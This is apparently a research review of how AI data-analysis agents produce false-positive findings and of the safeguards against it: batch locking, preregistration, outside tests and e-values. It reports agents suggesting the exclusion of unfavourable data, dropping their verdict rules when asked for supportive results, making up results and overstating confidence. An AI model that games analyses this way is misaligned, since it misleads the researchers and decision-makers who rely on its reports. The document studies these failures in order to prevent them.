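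With two batches of equal size, the agent might first lock an adjustment for past orders and get an effect of €1.60 in batch 1, with a standard error of €1.00. It then finds from batch 1's outcomes that the time since the last order predicts spending better, so it locks that feature for batch 2 and gets €0.10, with a standard error of €0.80. The final estimate is the average, €0.85, with a 95% interval from −€0.40 to €2.11. If the agent went back and applied the new feature to batch 1 as well, it might get €2.20 there and €1.15 overall, with an interval from €0.04 to €2.26. The interval would then exclude zero because of a choice the agent made after seeing batch 1's outcomes, so it would not be reliable evidence of an effect.

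Proposition 1 in the paper gives the general guarantee. It has three assumptions:

- The assignments in each batch are random and independent, with known probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1.
- The locked features and models depend only on information available before the reveal.
- The scores have finite variance.

Under these assumptions, the expected score in each batch equals that batch's true average effect, so the overall estimate is unbiased however the agent searches and whatever it learned from earlier batches. Under further technical conditions, a 95% interval contains the true effect at least 95% of the time as the number of units grows, but it may do so less often in small experiments. The features must also come from before the treatment, because adjusting for something the treatment changed would bias the result.

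### The same programs in a different order

He and colleagues also tested whether the rate was lower under the rule only because agents that see results batch by batch propose tamer adjustments. They took the adjustment programs that the agents had proposed under the rule, applied them all to the full data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%, depending on the model. The programs hadn't changed, so the protection must have come from locking them in advance.

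The larger check gives a cleaner estimate of the increase in errors because its baseline error rate is close to 5%. Choosing the analysis that most strongly rejected the true effect raised that rate to 7.5% with one model's programs and 8.0% with the other's. The models had proposed these programs without seeing any outcomes, so choosing among ten reasonable candidates is enough to raise the error rate, even if the agent doesn't adapt them to the results.

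### Setting data aside

The traditional way to search safely is to explore one part of the data and test on the rest. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces this method to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. The method is especially useful for agents because the exploration can take any form, including charts, hunches and abandoned code. It also works without random assignment. Stensrud (2026), in *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations*, recommends it for medical studies that use existing records to imitate a trial, and compares it to using a pilot study to settle the protocol of a large trial.

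The drawback is a smaller sample for the final test. He and colleagues compared the approaches using twelve models on ten tasks with a known effect. They used a fuller version of their agent that keeps every feature it finds useful. The table shows the average width of the confidence interval, relative to an analysis with no adjustment.

| Approach | Relative width |
|---|---|
| Three batches to choose the adjustment, seven to estimate the effect | 1.035 |
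| The agent's first proposal, fixed for all ten batches | 0.888 |
| Lock Before Reveal | 0.846 |

Setting aside three of ten batches widens an interval by a factor of 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. The adjustment recovered most of the lost precision but not all, so the agent would have done better not to search. Reserving less data for the search would have widened the interval less, but the researchers tried only this split.

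Splitting the data also becomes awkward when an agent has many questions. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (2026) notes that someone has to record which parts have been used, and that the number of possible analyses is limited. Splitting can't test some findings at all. For example, if a table has one row per hospital and the agent picks the hospital with the best result, the other half of the table contains no information about that hospital.

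### Fixing the plan beforehand

Preregistration means committing to an analysis plan before seeing the data. In the table above, the agent's first proposal is in effect a preregistered analysis, and it achieved almost three-quarters of the gain in precision that Lock Before Reveal did. The remaining difference is equivalent to having about 10% more data, which matters in an expensive trial but may not justify ten rounds of batching in a routine one. However, a fixed plan doesn't let the agent correct a poor first idea, as batching does.

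The usual form of preregistration also assumes that the data don't exist yet. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that this assumption fails when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts. A researcher can run the model many times, reword the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis, and only then register the prompt. The proposed remedy is to test the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run it on the first of those to be released.

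Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, where neither day should win more than half the time. The tests covered 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. Of the combinations that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% in the peer-review task and 72.7% in the food-diary task failed to produce it on the next. In a test the researchers preregistered, six of seven combinations failed to produce the false effect on the next model, Grok 4.20.

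The food-diary figure is hard to interpret. A combination counted as producing a false effect if it chose the second day in at least 53 of the 100 cases. Labels with no bias toward either day would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so some of the apparent successes were probably luck and wouldn't be expected to carry over to another model.

The protocol also doesn't transfer directly to data-analysis agents, because a new model will produce new labels but won't change an existing table. If positive reviews happen to be longer in a particular sample, the next model will find the same gap.

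An agent's plan also has to fix the agent's version, because an update may change which analyses it runs. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, propose freezing each new version and testing it on fresh null data before anyone uses it. They let Claude Sonnet 5.5 improve two analysts over ten rounds, one for drug-equivalence studies and one for product tests. False-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without these checks, but stayed at or below 4.5% and 4.4% with them. The checked analysts kept 82% and 96% of the power of the best valid updates.

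### Stopping when the result looks good

Lock Before Reveal gives a valid interval after any batch if the researcher decided in advance to stop there. It doesn't make it valid for an agent to watch the running result and stop as soon as it is significant. With ten equally spaced looks at the 5% level, stopping this way would produce a false positive in about 19% of null experiments, even if the analysis never changed.

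*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that staff at Meta use to analyse product experiments. Users asked it questions such as "Is there any 7-day period where [treatment group] is stat-sig?", and in a number of sessions the agent itself suggested dropping days with unfavourable results. Searches like this are a greater concern than arithmetic errors, because ordinary code calculates every number in the agent's reports. They used to take an analyst hours and now take seconds.

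Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions added after the results were known, and extensions of running experiments. The agent may look anywhere when tracing a fault, but decisions to launch a product should depend on the metrics, success criteria and duration that the team fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues don't report how many bad analyses the audit catches.

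Other methods allow flexible stopping from the start. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system for testing scientific hypotheses in which an agent designs each test without seeing the data it will use. The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, and multiplies the e-values together. In one example, p-values of 1 and 0.0088 became e-values of 0.5 and 5.3, for a product of 2.67. The product has to reach 20 at the 5% level, so the agent continued, and a later p-value of 0.00047 raised the product to 30.78. The agent can stop at any point without raising the false-positive rate above 5%. A weak result counts against the hypothesis because it shrinks the product.

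### When the agent has already seen the table

Batches can be cut from existing data instead of arriving over time. In their study, He and colleagues split existing tables into batches without looking at the outcomes, and anyone with a large table from a randomized experiment could do the same. But something outside the agent has to hide the outcomes, because an agent that has the whole file in its folder will normally open it at once. When Gunsilius and colleagues examined thousands of runs on data about fast-food restaurants, 94% of the agents had inspected the data within the first tenth of their steps.

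Once the agent has seen a single fixed table, no unseen batch remains for a locked analysis. Batching is also impractical for very small tables, such as the one with nine tumours in the earlier example. Proposition 1 requires random assignment, which most uploaded tables lack, including the product reviews.

For a table the agent has already analysed, Gunsilius and colleagues propose estimating how much the results influenced its choice. Their method has three steps:

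1. Run the agent's final code on many random subsamples of the table, and separate those with a p-value at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
2. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again.
3. Raise the p-value according to how much more often it does so when the result looks good.

In one case, the agent reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants (p = 0.0123). It chose this analysis again in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples but only 32 of 500 others. The corrected p-value is 0.0299, so the result remains significant. The method doesn't require counting the analyses the agent tried, unlike a correction for the number of tests.

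In simulated trials with no effect, statistical guidance reduced the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The initial rate is far above the 11.1% in He and colleagues' study because the agents could also choose the outcome and the sample, and because the prompt asked for a compelling finding.

The correction required 640 further runs of the agent for each reported result. In 19 of 99 analyses, the agent never chose the original analysis again in those runs, so the method could not give an estimate and treated the result as not significant. The correction also misses more real effects than a test fixed in advance. In trials with a moderate true effect, and with 240 further runs each, it detected the effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the fixed test.

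## Forecasting agents: setting the standard of evidence in one sentence

Adding a sentence to an agent's prompt takes almost no extra work, whereas correcting its p-value afterwards can take hundreds of further runs. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested such a sentence on agents that look for ways to forecast financial returns. When the data contained no real signal, four agents reported a successful forecasting model in 16% to 44% of cases. Liu then told the three commercial agents to require significance at the 5% level, accounting for everything they had tried. Their rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also found far fewer of the real signals in data that contained them.

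The experiment dates from November 2026 and used four agents. The three commercial agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra from OpenAI. The fourth ran on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

### Seven hundred months and eight candidates

Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns and eight unnamed series that might help predict them. Its task was to build a model that it believed would beat the expanding historical mean, a benchmark that forecasts next month's return as the average of all returns so far. The instructions allowed it to conclude that no model would beat the benchmark.

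Liu generated the returns with two equations:

r(t+1) = μ + βx(t) + ε(t+1)

x(t+1) = φx(t) + u(t+1)

In this model, r is the return, x is the true predictor, and ε and u are random shocks. The predictor drifts slowly when φ is 0.95, but when φ is 0.5 its past values have little effect after a few months. In half of the samples, the two shocks had a correlation of −0.8, which biases estimates of β. The other seven series were unrelated to returns.

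The size of β determines R², the share of the variation in returns that the predictor explains. Liu set R² to 0, 0.25%, 0.5% or 1%. The 80 samples with an R² of zero were null, meaning that none of the eight series predicted returns. Another 30 null samples contained an especially slow-moving series, for a total of 110 null samples.

The agents wrote Python code without internet access and could make up to 40 calls to run it and log the models they tried. A separate program scored each submitted model on 360 later months that the agent couldn't see.

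For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same 700 months, regressing returns on each of the eight series and on the asset's own average return over the previous 12 months. The standard errors allow for shocks that vary in size or carry over from month to month. Holm's correction accounts for the nine tests, so the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, or 0.0056, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.8.

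Even the strongest signal is hard to find by this standard. With an R² of 1%, the true predictor's t will on average be about

√(700 × 0.01/0.99) ≈ 2.7

Since t varies from sample to sample by about 1 in either direction, the true predictor passes only about half the time.

### The standard the agents chose

| | False positives (110 null samples) | Detection at R² = 1% (80 samples) |
|---|---|---|
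| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

Nobody had asked the agents to meet a significance level, so the 34% rate reflects the standard of evidence Opus applied by default rather than a failure to follow instructions.

The agents' stated probabilities help explain that choice. Liu asked each agent how likely its model was to beat the benchmark in the later months. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents without the 5% rule, the stated probability was at least 50% when the conclusion was positive and below 50% when it was negative. The agents seem to have judged whether success was more likely than not. That is a natural reading of a request for a model they believe will win, but it is a much weaker standard than a 5% test.

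The agents also overestimated their models' chances of winning. When Opus reached a positive conclusion, it gave its model a 59% chance of winning on average, but the model won 41% of the time. The figures were 69% and 48% for Sol, 66% and 35% for Terra, and 54% and 8% for Qwen.

The conventional test gave false positives in 9 of 110 samples, or 8%, which is above its nominal 5%. The excess could easily be chance, and the samples were somewhat unlucky. At least one of the eight series looked significant before the correction in 51% of the 80 main null samples, compared with 39% in a much larger simulation. That 39% is still above the 34% that eight exact, independent tests would give, so the standard errors are probably a little too small as well.

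### Comparing at the same false-positive rate

Opus detected 74% of the real signals and the conventional test 56%, but this doesn't make Opus the better judge, since an agent that always answered yes would detect 100%. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) calls it unreasonable to compare the power of tests whose false-positive rates differ noticeably. The usual remedy is size adjustment, which in *ForeComp* (2026), for example, means choosing the threshold that gives exactly 5% false positives on null data and measuring detection at that threshold.

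Liu adjusted in the other direction, loosening the conventional test until it made as many false positives as each agent. Opus had a rate of 36% in the 80 main null samples. If the nine tests are independent and each has a probability p of a false positive, the test matches Opus when

1 − (1 − p)⁹ = 0.36

p ≈ 0.048

The loosened test therefore accepts any series with a t above about 2.0, where it previously required 2.8. A true predictor with an average t of 2.7 passes about 75% of the time. When it fails, one of the eight other tests passes by chance in about a third of cases, and that also counts as a detection, because Liu scored only whether the conclusion was positive. The total is

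0.75 + 0.25 × 0.33 ≈ 0.83

Liu's simulation gives about 84%, so Opus did 10 percentage points worse than an equally permissive test. The 95% interval runs from 21 points worse to 2 points better.

Liu also matched the rates on the same samples the agents had analysed, and Opus was 6 points ahead (interval −6 to 14). The results differ because these null samples happened to contain unusually many misleading series, so the test needs less loosening to reach 36% and then detects fewer real signals. This comparison reflects what the agents faced, but it relies on only 80 null samples.

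The differences were −10 and −1 points for Sol and −3 and +11 for Terra, and all four intervals include zero. A looser standard is enough to explain why Opus and Terra detected more signals than the conventional test. Qwen was clearly worse under both methods, by 42 and 26 points, and reported success almost as often when there was no signal as when there was one.

Psychologists have long used signal-detection theory to separate good judgement from caution, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that decide whether to act. With a detection rate H and a false-positive rate F, the two measures are

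sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means better judgement, and a higher c means more caution. Dong and colleagues showed that the two can come apart. They trained four models to imitate versions of themselves that they had nudged toward acting, and the criterion moved without a significant change in sensitivity. For Opus in Liu's experiment, d′ is about 1.0 and c is −0.1.

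### The 5% sentence

Liu told the agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no out-of-sample predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The rule didn't specify a test or a correction method.

| | False positives, without and with the rule | Detection at R² = 1%, without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
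| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

The starting figures for Sol and Terra differ from the earlier ones because Liu ran both again without the rule. This was a precaution, since OpenAI offers them under undated names and the model behind a name can change. On the same 80 samples and with the same instructions, Terra's detection rate had fallen from 84% to 71%, a net change of ten samples. Two runs of Terra on the same sample disagree about 20% of the time, which would typically shift the total by only about four samples.

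On the null samples, 100 conclusions changed from positive to negative under the rule and none changed the other way. Every run still ended with a verdict, so the agents weren't giving up.

Opus may have become better at distinguishing signals from noise, as well as more cautious. Its c rose to about 0.95 and its d′ to about 1.65, whereas tightening the conventional test by the same amount raises the test's d′ only from about 1.35 to 1.5. At the false-positive rate Opus had under the rule, the conventional test detects about 39% of the signals, while Opus detects 45%. But that rate is based on three false positives in 80 samples, too few to establish an improvement. It's also uncertain whether Opus keeps its false-positive rate to 5%, since the interval for its rate over all 110 null samples extends to 8%.

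Sol and Terra were too strict. They had no false positives in the 80 main null samples, but they detected only 6% and 15% of the signals, while a conventional test at the 1% level detects about 25%. One possible reason is how they corrected for the number of models they tried. An agent that tried 30 models and divided the 5% significance level by 30 would need a t-statistic of about 3.1, which the true predictor reaches about a third of the time. If many of the 30 models were near-copies, that correction would be much too severe. An agent that held out half of the 700 months for its own test would miss even more signals, because the true predictor's average t-statistic would drop to 1.9.

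A model can have a 60% chance of beating the benchmark and still fail a test at the 5% level, so the rule should have produced many negative conclusions with stated probabilities above 50%. Instead, in 557 of 570 runs, positive conclusions still came with probabilities above 50% and negative ones with probabilities below it. The agents seem to have chosen the probability to match the conclusion, so it adds little information about the model.

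Whether the rule is worth using depends on how common real signals are. Suppose a researcher gives Opus 1,000 datasets, 100 of which contain a signal with an R² of 1%. Without the rule, Opus reports 74 real signals and about 300 false ones. With it, Opus reports 45 real signals and about 25 false ones, so the share of its findings that are true rises from a fifth to almost two-thirds. Sol's real findings would fall from 59 to six, and its false ones from 180 to hardly any. Someone about to invest money may accept losing real findings to avoid false ones. A researcher who can easily check each lead on new data would probably prefer a looser level, such as 20%, but Liu tested only 5%.

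### A sentence about earlier research

The conclusions also changed when Liu added a sentence that had nothing to do with the data. In a separate experiment, the commercial agents analysed the same 160 samples under three sets of instructions. One included a claim that prior research indicated a genuine signal, another included a claim that timing the market was very unlikely to work, and the neutral version included neither. The table shows how often each agent reported success.

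| | Sceptical | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some shift is reasonable, because an analyst judging whether success is more likely than not should need less new evidence if earlier studies really had found a signal. But the optimistic sentence was just as common in samples without a signal, where it produced more false positives. A significance test would have given the same answer under all three instructions. Liu's trial of the 5% rule included no sentence about prior research, so we don't know whether the rule would still work alongside an optimistic one.

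Liu built these samples by resampling shocks from real stock returns, so some sequences of returns occurred more than once. Some of the submitted models forecast the next month by matching a repeated sequence. When Liu rescored Terra's affected runs in the way least favourable to the finding, the gap between optimistic and sceptical instructions shrank from 53 points to 42.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, 20 times per instruction. A prompt that gave the agents an anti-immigration researcher's views changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts, although in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) assigned personas did lead agents to opposing conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked for supportive results,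 the share of Claude Code's runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates barely changed. The agent had mostly left out its rule for turning estimates into a verdict, rather than relaxing it.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

Liu suggests having someone else apply the rule, so that the agent can't leave it out. The agent searches and submits a forecast, and someone else then applies a test fixed in advance, using data the agent never had. Liu tried this with the Clark–West test, which compares the errors of two forecasts and allows for the noise from estimating a more complicated model. On the 360 later months, the test gave at most 5% false positives and detected 25% to 28% of the signals with an R² of 1%.

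Opus with the 5% sentence did better, at 45%. It could use all 700 months both to find a model and to judge it, while the outside test had about half as much data and could succeed only if the agent had submitted a good model. Batch-by-batch locking, from the page-layout example, is one way to waste less data. The outside test has a lower detection rate, but it gives the researcher a known standard of evidence that doesn't change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

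A well-designed outside rule can also detect more real effects than an agent that judges its own tests. Huang and colleagues compared the two in 2025, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a target false-positive rate of 10%. On questions about which genes regulate an immune signal, an agent that ran and judged its own tests had no false positives but detected only 1% of the real effects. POPPER, which uses a fixed rule to combine the evidence from several tests, had 8% false positives and detected 58%. But the rule still depends on the agent for its p-values. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER's false-positive rate on the same questions was 78%.

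Finance researchers have gone furthest in separating the two jobs, partly because new data arrive every trading day. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, let agents propose investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected return. Software that the agent can't alter then scores each factor only on the days after its submission. It does this by betting a little imaginary capital each day on the factor's ranking being right:

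capital = (1 + λ₁X₁) × (1 + λ₂X₂) × …

X is the day's rank correlation between the ranking and the returns, and λ is the stake, which the software sets before the day begins. A worthless factor's capital isn't expected to grow, no matter how the agent chose the factor. To allow for up to 2,000 submissions at the 5% level, the first factor's capital must reach 40,000 times its starting value (2,000/0.05).

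In tests on about ten years of Chinese stock prices, with a language model proposing the factors, this procedure accepted about 12 factors per simulated campaign that were too weak to be worth trading. Three looser rules that mimic common practice accepted between 37 and 78 such factors. The drawback was that a good factor typically took about 500 trading days to pass.

A simpler test gets much of the benefit. Qu and colleagues also tested each factor once, after 500 days, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. When a script proposed factors from four families, this test accepted 16 weak factors, compared with 12 for the betting procedure. With nine families, it accepted 41, compared with 10. Yet in the four-family comparison, the simpler test's portfolios had better returns for their risk. This is because the betting procedure, though statistically sound, favours factors that predict the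 next day well, and those are expensive to trade.

An outside judge also needs to know how many analyses the agent tried. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) recorded every trading strategy that a GPT-4.1 agent tested. The best of 102 trials had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for simply holding the stocks. But the best of 102 worthless strategies would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck, and 1.69 was not significantly higher than that. Over the next four years, the strategy's ratio was 0.18.

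Correcting for the number of trials doesn't catch contaminated data. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it passed the correction with a Sharpe ratio of 35. The safeguard was to give the agent no tool that could express such a strategy.

Gencay's calculations also show how slowly evidence accumulates. The t-statistic for a strategy is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a respectable ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2. Many strategies that really work will therefore fail a strict test for lack of data.

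Keeping the jobs separate matters more when an agent builds on its own results. Michael Lindon of Netflix points out that false discoveries then lead the agent to further hypotheses based on noise. *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (Pan, Ding and Giesecke, 2026) proposes testing the whole discovery process by rerunning it from a series of past dates, using only the data available at each one. One good result could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation when the process repeatedly finds factors that hold up.

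### Where the conventional test had an advantage

Liu's simulation suits the conventional test unusually well. Each sample contains at most one true predictor, its effect is linear, and the test checks for that effect directly. An agent gains nothing by searching for curves, combinations or changes over time, which are the patterns a researcher would want an agent to look for. The experiment can't show whether agents would beat the test on data that contain such patterns.

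In conditions that suit it, the conventional test was also more useful for forecasting than the agents. Suppose a forecaster uses the agent's model after a positive conclusion and the historical mean otherwise. At an R² of 1%, this rule reduced the squared forecast error by 0.16% to 0.17% on average with the commercial agents, but increased it by 5.74% with Qwen. Using the conventional test instead of an agent reduced the error by 0.23%. In the main null samples, following any of the four agents made forecasts worse on average.

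Unlike simulated returns, real returns may already be in a model's training data. Liu found that Opus could recall some historical factor returns without any tools. Withholding the last ten years of a published series may therefore not provide a fair out-of-sample test. Only returns from after the model's training are certain to be new to it, but at an R² of 1%, it takes decades of monthly returns to tell a signal from noise.

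## Re-analysis of studies with null results

The forecasting agents had to find a pattern as well as judge it. An agent that re-analyses a published study has fewer places to look for a finding, because the paper supplies the question, the data and usually the method. Papers that found no effect are a good test of whether agents invent findings anyway, but they are rare. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data on about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that rely on statistics report only null findings in their abstracts, so a model trained on this literature was probably trained on few analyses that found no effect.

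Re-analyzing a study with a published null result is a weaker test for spurious findings than analyzing null data, because the true effect may be small rather than zero. An agent that finds a significant effect in the study's data could therefore be right. If it finds one only when the prompt encourages it to, though, the finding probably comes from the prompt.

### Four papers and eight prompts

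Asher and colleagues (2026) gave data from four political science papers with null or near-null results to two coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on GPT-5.2-Codex. They used eight prompts, which combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. Each agent analyzed each paper's data ten times with each prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

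Under neutral prompts, the agents' estimates were stable and they didn't invent effects. The estimates also stayed stable when the prompt asked outright for significant results, and the agents refused such requests as scientific misconduct, according to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure*, a follow-up experiment (Balani and Panda, 2026). Andy Hall, a Stanford political economist who worked on the study, writes in *AI is already 10x-ing academic research. How do we get to 100x?* that the agents were "surprisingly responsible" and even scolded the researchers. Balani and Panda add that rewording the request could undo this restraint, and that the estimates then moved most in the studies whose design left the analyst the most choices.

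The neutral result is much better than that of the forecasting agents, which reported a model in 16% to 44% of datasets with no signal. But the tasks were very different. A forecasting agent could build any model and set its own standard of evidence, while a political science paper typically specifies one cause, one outcome and a way to compare them.

Four papers are also a small sample, however many sessions the researchers ran on each. And because the papers were already public, the models may have reproduced the null results from memory rather than through statistical restraint. In pilot runs for another experiment, described in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents recalled a famous study's published findings from training instead of analysing the data.

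### How much a described method leaves open

Agents are now good at carrying out analyses that others have designed. Hall gave Claude his own 2020 study of voting by mail and asked it to replicate the findings and add new elections. All twelve coefficients in the main tables matched. In the extended data, Claude found that voting by mail raises turnout by about two percentage points but has no systematic effect on the Democratic vote share. A PhD student who redid the work by hand found some mistakes, but the two datasets had a correlation above 0.99. Claude reported the null result on vote share plainly, though it had the published paper as a guide.

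Larger tests had similar results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) used 221 tasks from 54 papers and says Claude Code and Codex are beginning to reliably execute established workflows when they have the original data and code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the code themselves for 48 papers that people had already reproduced. For the three best agents, the new coefficient had the same sign as the original over 85% of the time and fell within the original's 95% confidence interval over 70% of the time.

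Alizadeh and colleagues tested how well Claude Code and Codex could reproduce a study with and without its original code. The agents tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 paper by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no general effect of immigration on support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched every number except one that the published table marks incorrectly. With only the description of the methods, they almost never matched a coefficient exactly, but Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of coefficients and Codex for 78%.

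Even with a written method, the agents' results differed from the paper's in sign or significance roughly a quarter of the time. Much of this came from gaps in the paper rather than poor statistics. For example, the survey recorded a missing household income as 999,996. If an agent leaves that code in as a number, it is treated as the actual income of everyone who declined to answer, which can distort a regression just as the extreme tumour did. Neither the paper nor its supplement specifies how to handle the code. Choices of this kind changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

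### Stable estimates and unstable verdicts

In a well-known experiment, 73 human teams also studied Brady and Finnigan's question, and they disagreed widely despite analysing the same data. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 runs each of Claude Code (on Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5), this time letting the agents design the analysis. They compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

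| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models per team or run | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Significant: immigration lowers support | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significant: immigration raises support | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |

Most models in all three groups agree with the published null result. But if there were no effect and every test were exact, only 2.5% of models would be significant in each direction. The excess over 2.5% could reflect real effects on some outcomes, or standard errors that are too small because people in the same country resemble one another. A typical Claude Code run contained about ten significant estimates in the direction of the hypothesis, so an agent could make the hypothesis look supported by reporting only those, without running any new models.

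Alizadeh and colleagues separate the design of an analysis from the verdict, the step that turns many estimates into one conclusion. An agent's rule for the verdict might be that the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code mostly left out its rule when prompted for supportive results. Human teams were not strict about this step either. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded.

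Balani and Panda isolated the last step by giving a model finished statistics from four synthetic studies and varying only the instruction for describing them. One study had a clear effect. In another, an apparent difference disappeared once the regression accounted for response length. The other two found no effect, one with 120 observations and one with only 24. A judge model compared each description with the correct interpretation. The table shows how often the descriptions were wrong in substance, with 30 responses per cell.

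| Study | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to seek significance | Asked to seek flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Difference explained by length | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, 120 observations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No effect, 24 observations | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The model never reported the larger null study as a positive finding, even when the prompt told it to search persistently for positive signals. Its tone shifted in 90% of those responses, but its conclusion stayed correct. It also didn't report the difference explained by length as a finding, probably because the statistics it received already included the regression showing that length explained it.

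Most of the responses behind the small study's 100% figure declined to claim an effect and mentioned the small sample, but then overstated the result as a clean or credible null. The 95% confidence interval for the main difference ran from −0.171 to 0.024, about 20 times as wide as in the larger study (−0.006 to 0.004). The small study was compatible with a sizeable negative difference, so the model should have called it inconclusive.

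The two combinations with error rates of 97% and 100% account for 59 of the 88 errors in Balani and Panda's table, not nearly all of them, as the paper states. Another 21 come from the request to find flaws in the small study. The experiment also used only one set of statistics per type of study, so 30 responses show how consistently the model interprets that set. Another set with the same basic pattern might produce different results.

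### When the agent chooses the method

Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate but let the agent decide how to clean the data and which control variables and statistical model to use. The three questions were whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. Four language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) worked under five personas. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two encouraged the agent to look for support, one of them strongly.

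Effect sizes, p-values and verdicts all varied with the model and the persona. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical persona and the one most eager for confirmation by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Most of this difference came from encouraging the agents to search, and personas that merely believed or doubted the hypothesis differed only modestly.

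A separate model audited the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as made-up results or estimates of the wrong quantity. It rejected 23% of runs with the neutral persona and 57% of those with the strongest encouragement. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 5% and 48%. Searching for support therefore often left errors that an auditor could find, but the runs that passed still differed by persona.

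Agents can also disagree when they aren't given personas. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The agents differed considerably in how they measured the same concept. For example, some measured trading volume in dollars and others in shares. If a fund's price doubles while the number of shares traded falls by 20%, the dollar volume rises by 60%. An agent measuring dollars would then report growth and one measuring shares would report a decline, and both would be right about what they measured. Some of the questions left little room for such choices and produced little variation, as City Journal points out in an article on the experiment.

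### Personas on the immigration data

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* found a much stronger effect of belief alone. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, analysed four disputed questions, including the one about immigration and social policy. Each agent received a paragraph stating a prior belief, followed by an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, reading the results of each round before planning the next. At the end, it chose one of the 100 models to report.

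Among 42 human teams with a stated view on immigration, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, which means they disagreed by 2.8 percentage points about how much support for welfare changes with each percentage point of immigration. For the agents the difference was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The agents differed only in the paragraph, but the human teams already held their views, so other differences between the two camps, such as their training, may have contributed to the human gap.

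The researchers also shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship to attitudes. The personas still reported estimates that leaned in opposite directions, with a gap of 0.008. The agents' choices must have produced this gap, since the shuffled data contained no real effect. It is 40% of the gap in the real data, where genuine differences between countries probably allowed the agents' choices to change the estimates more.

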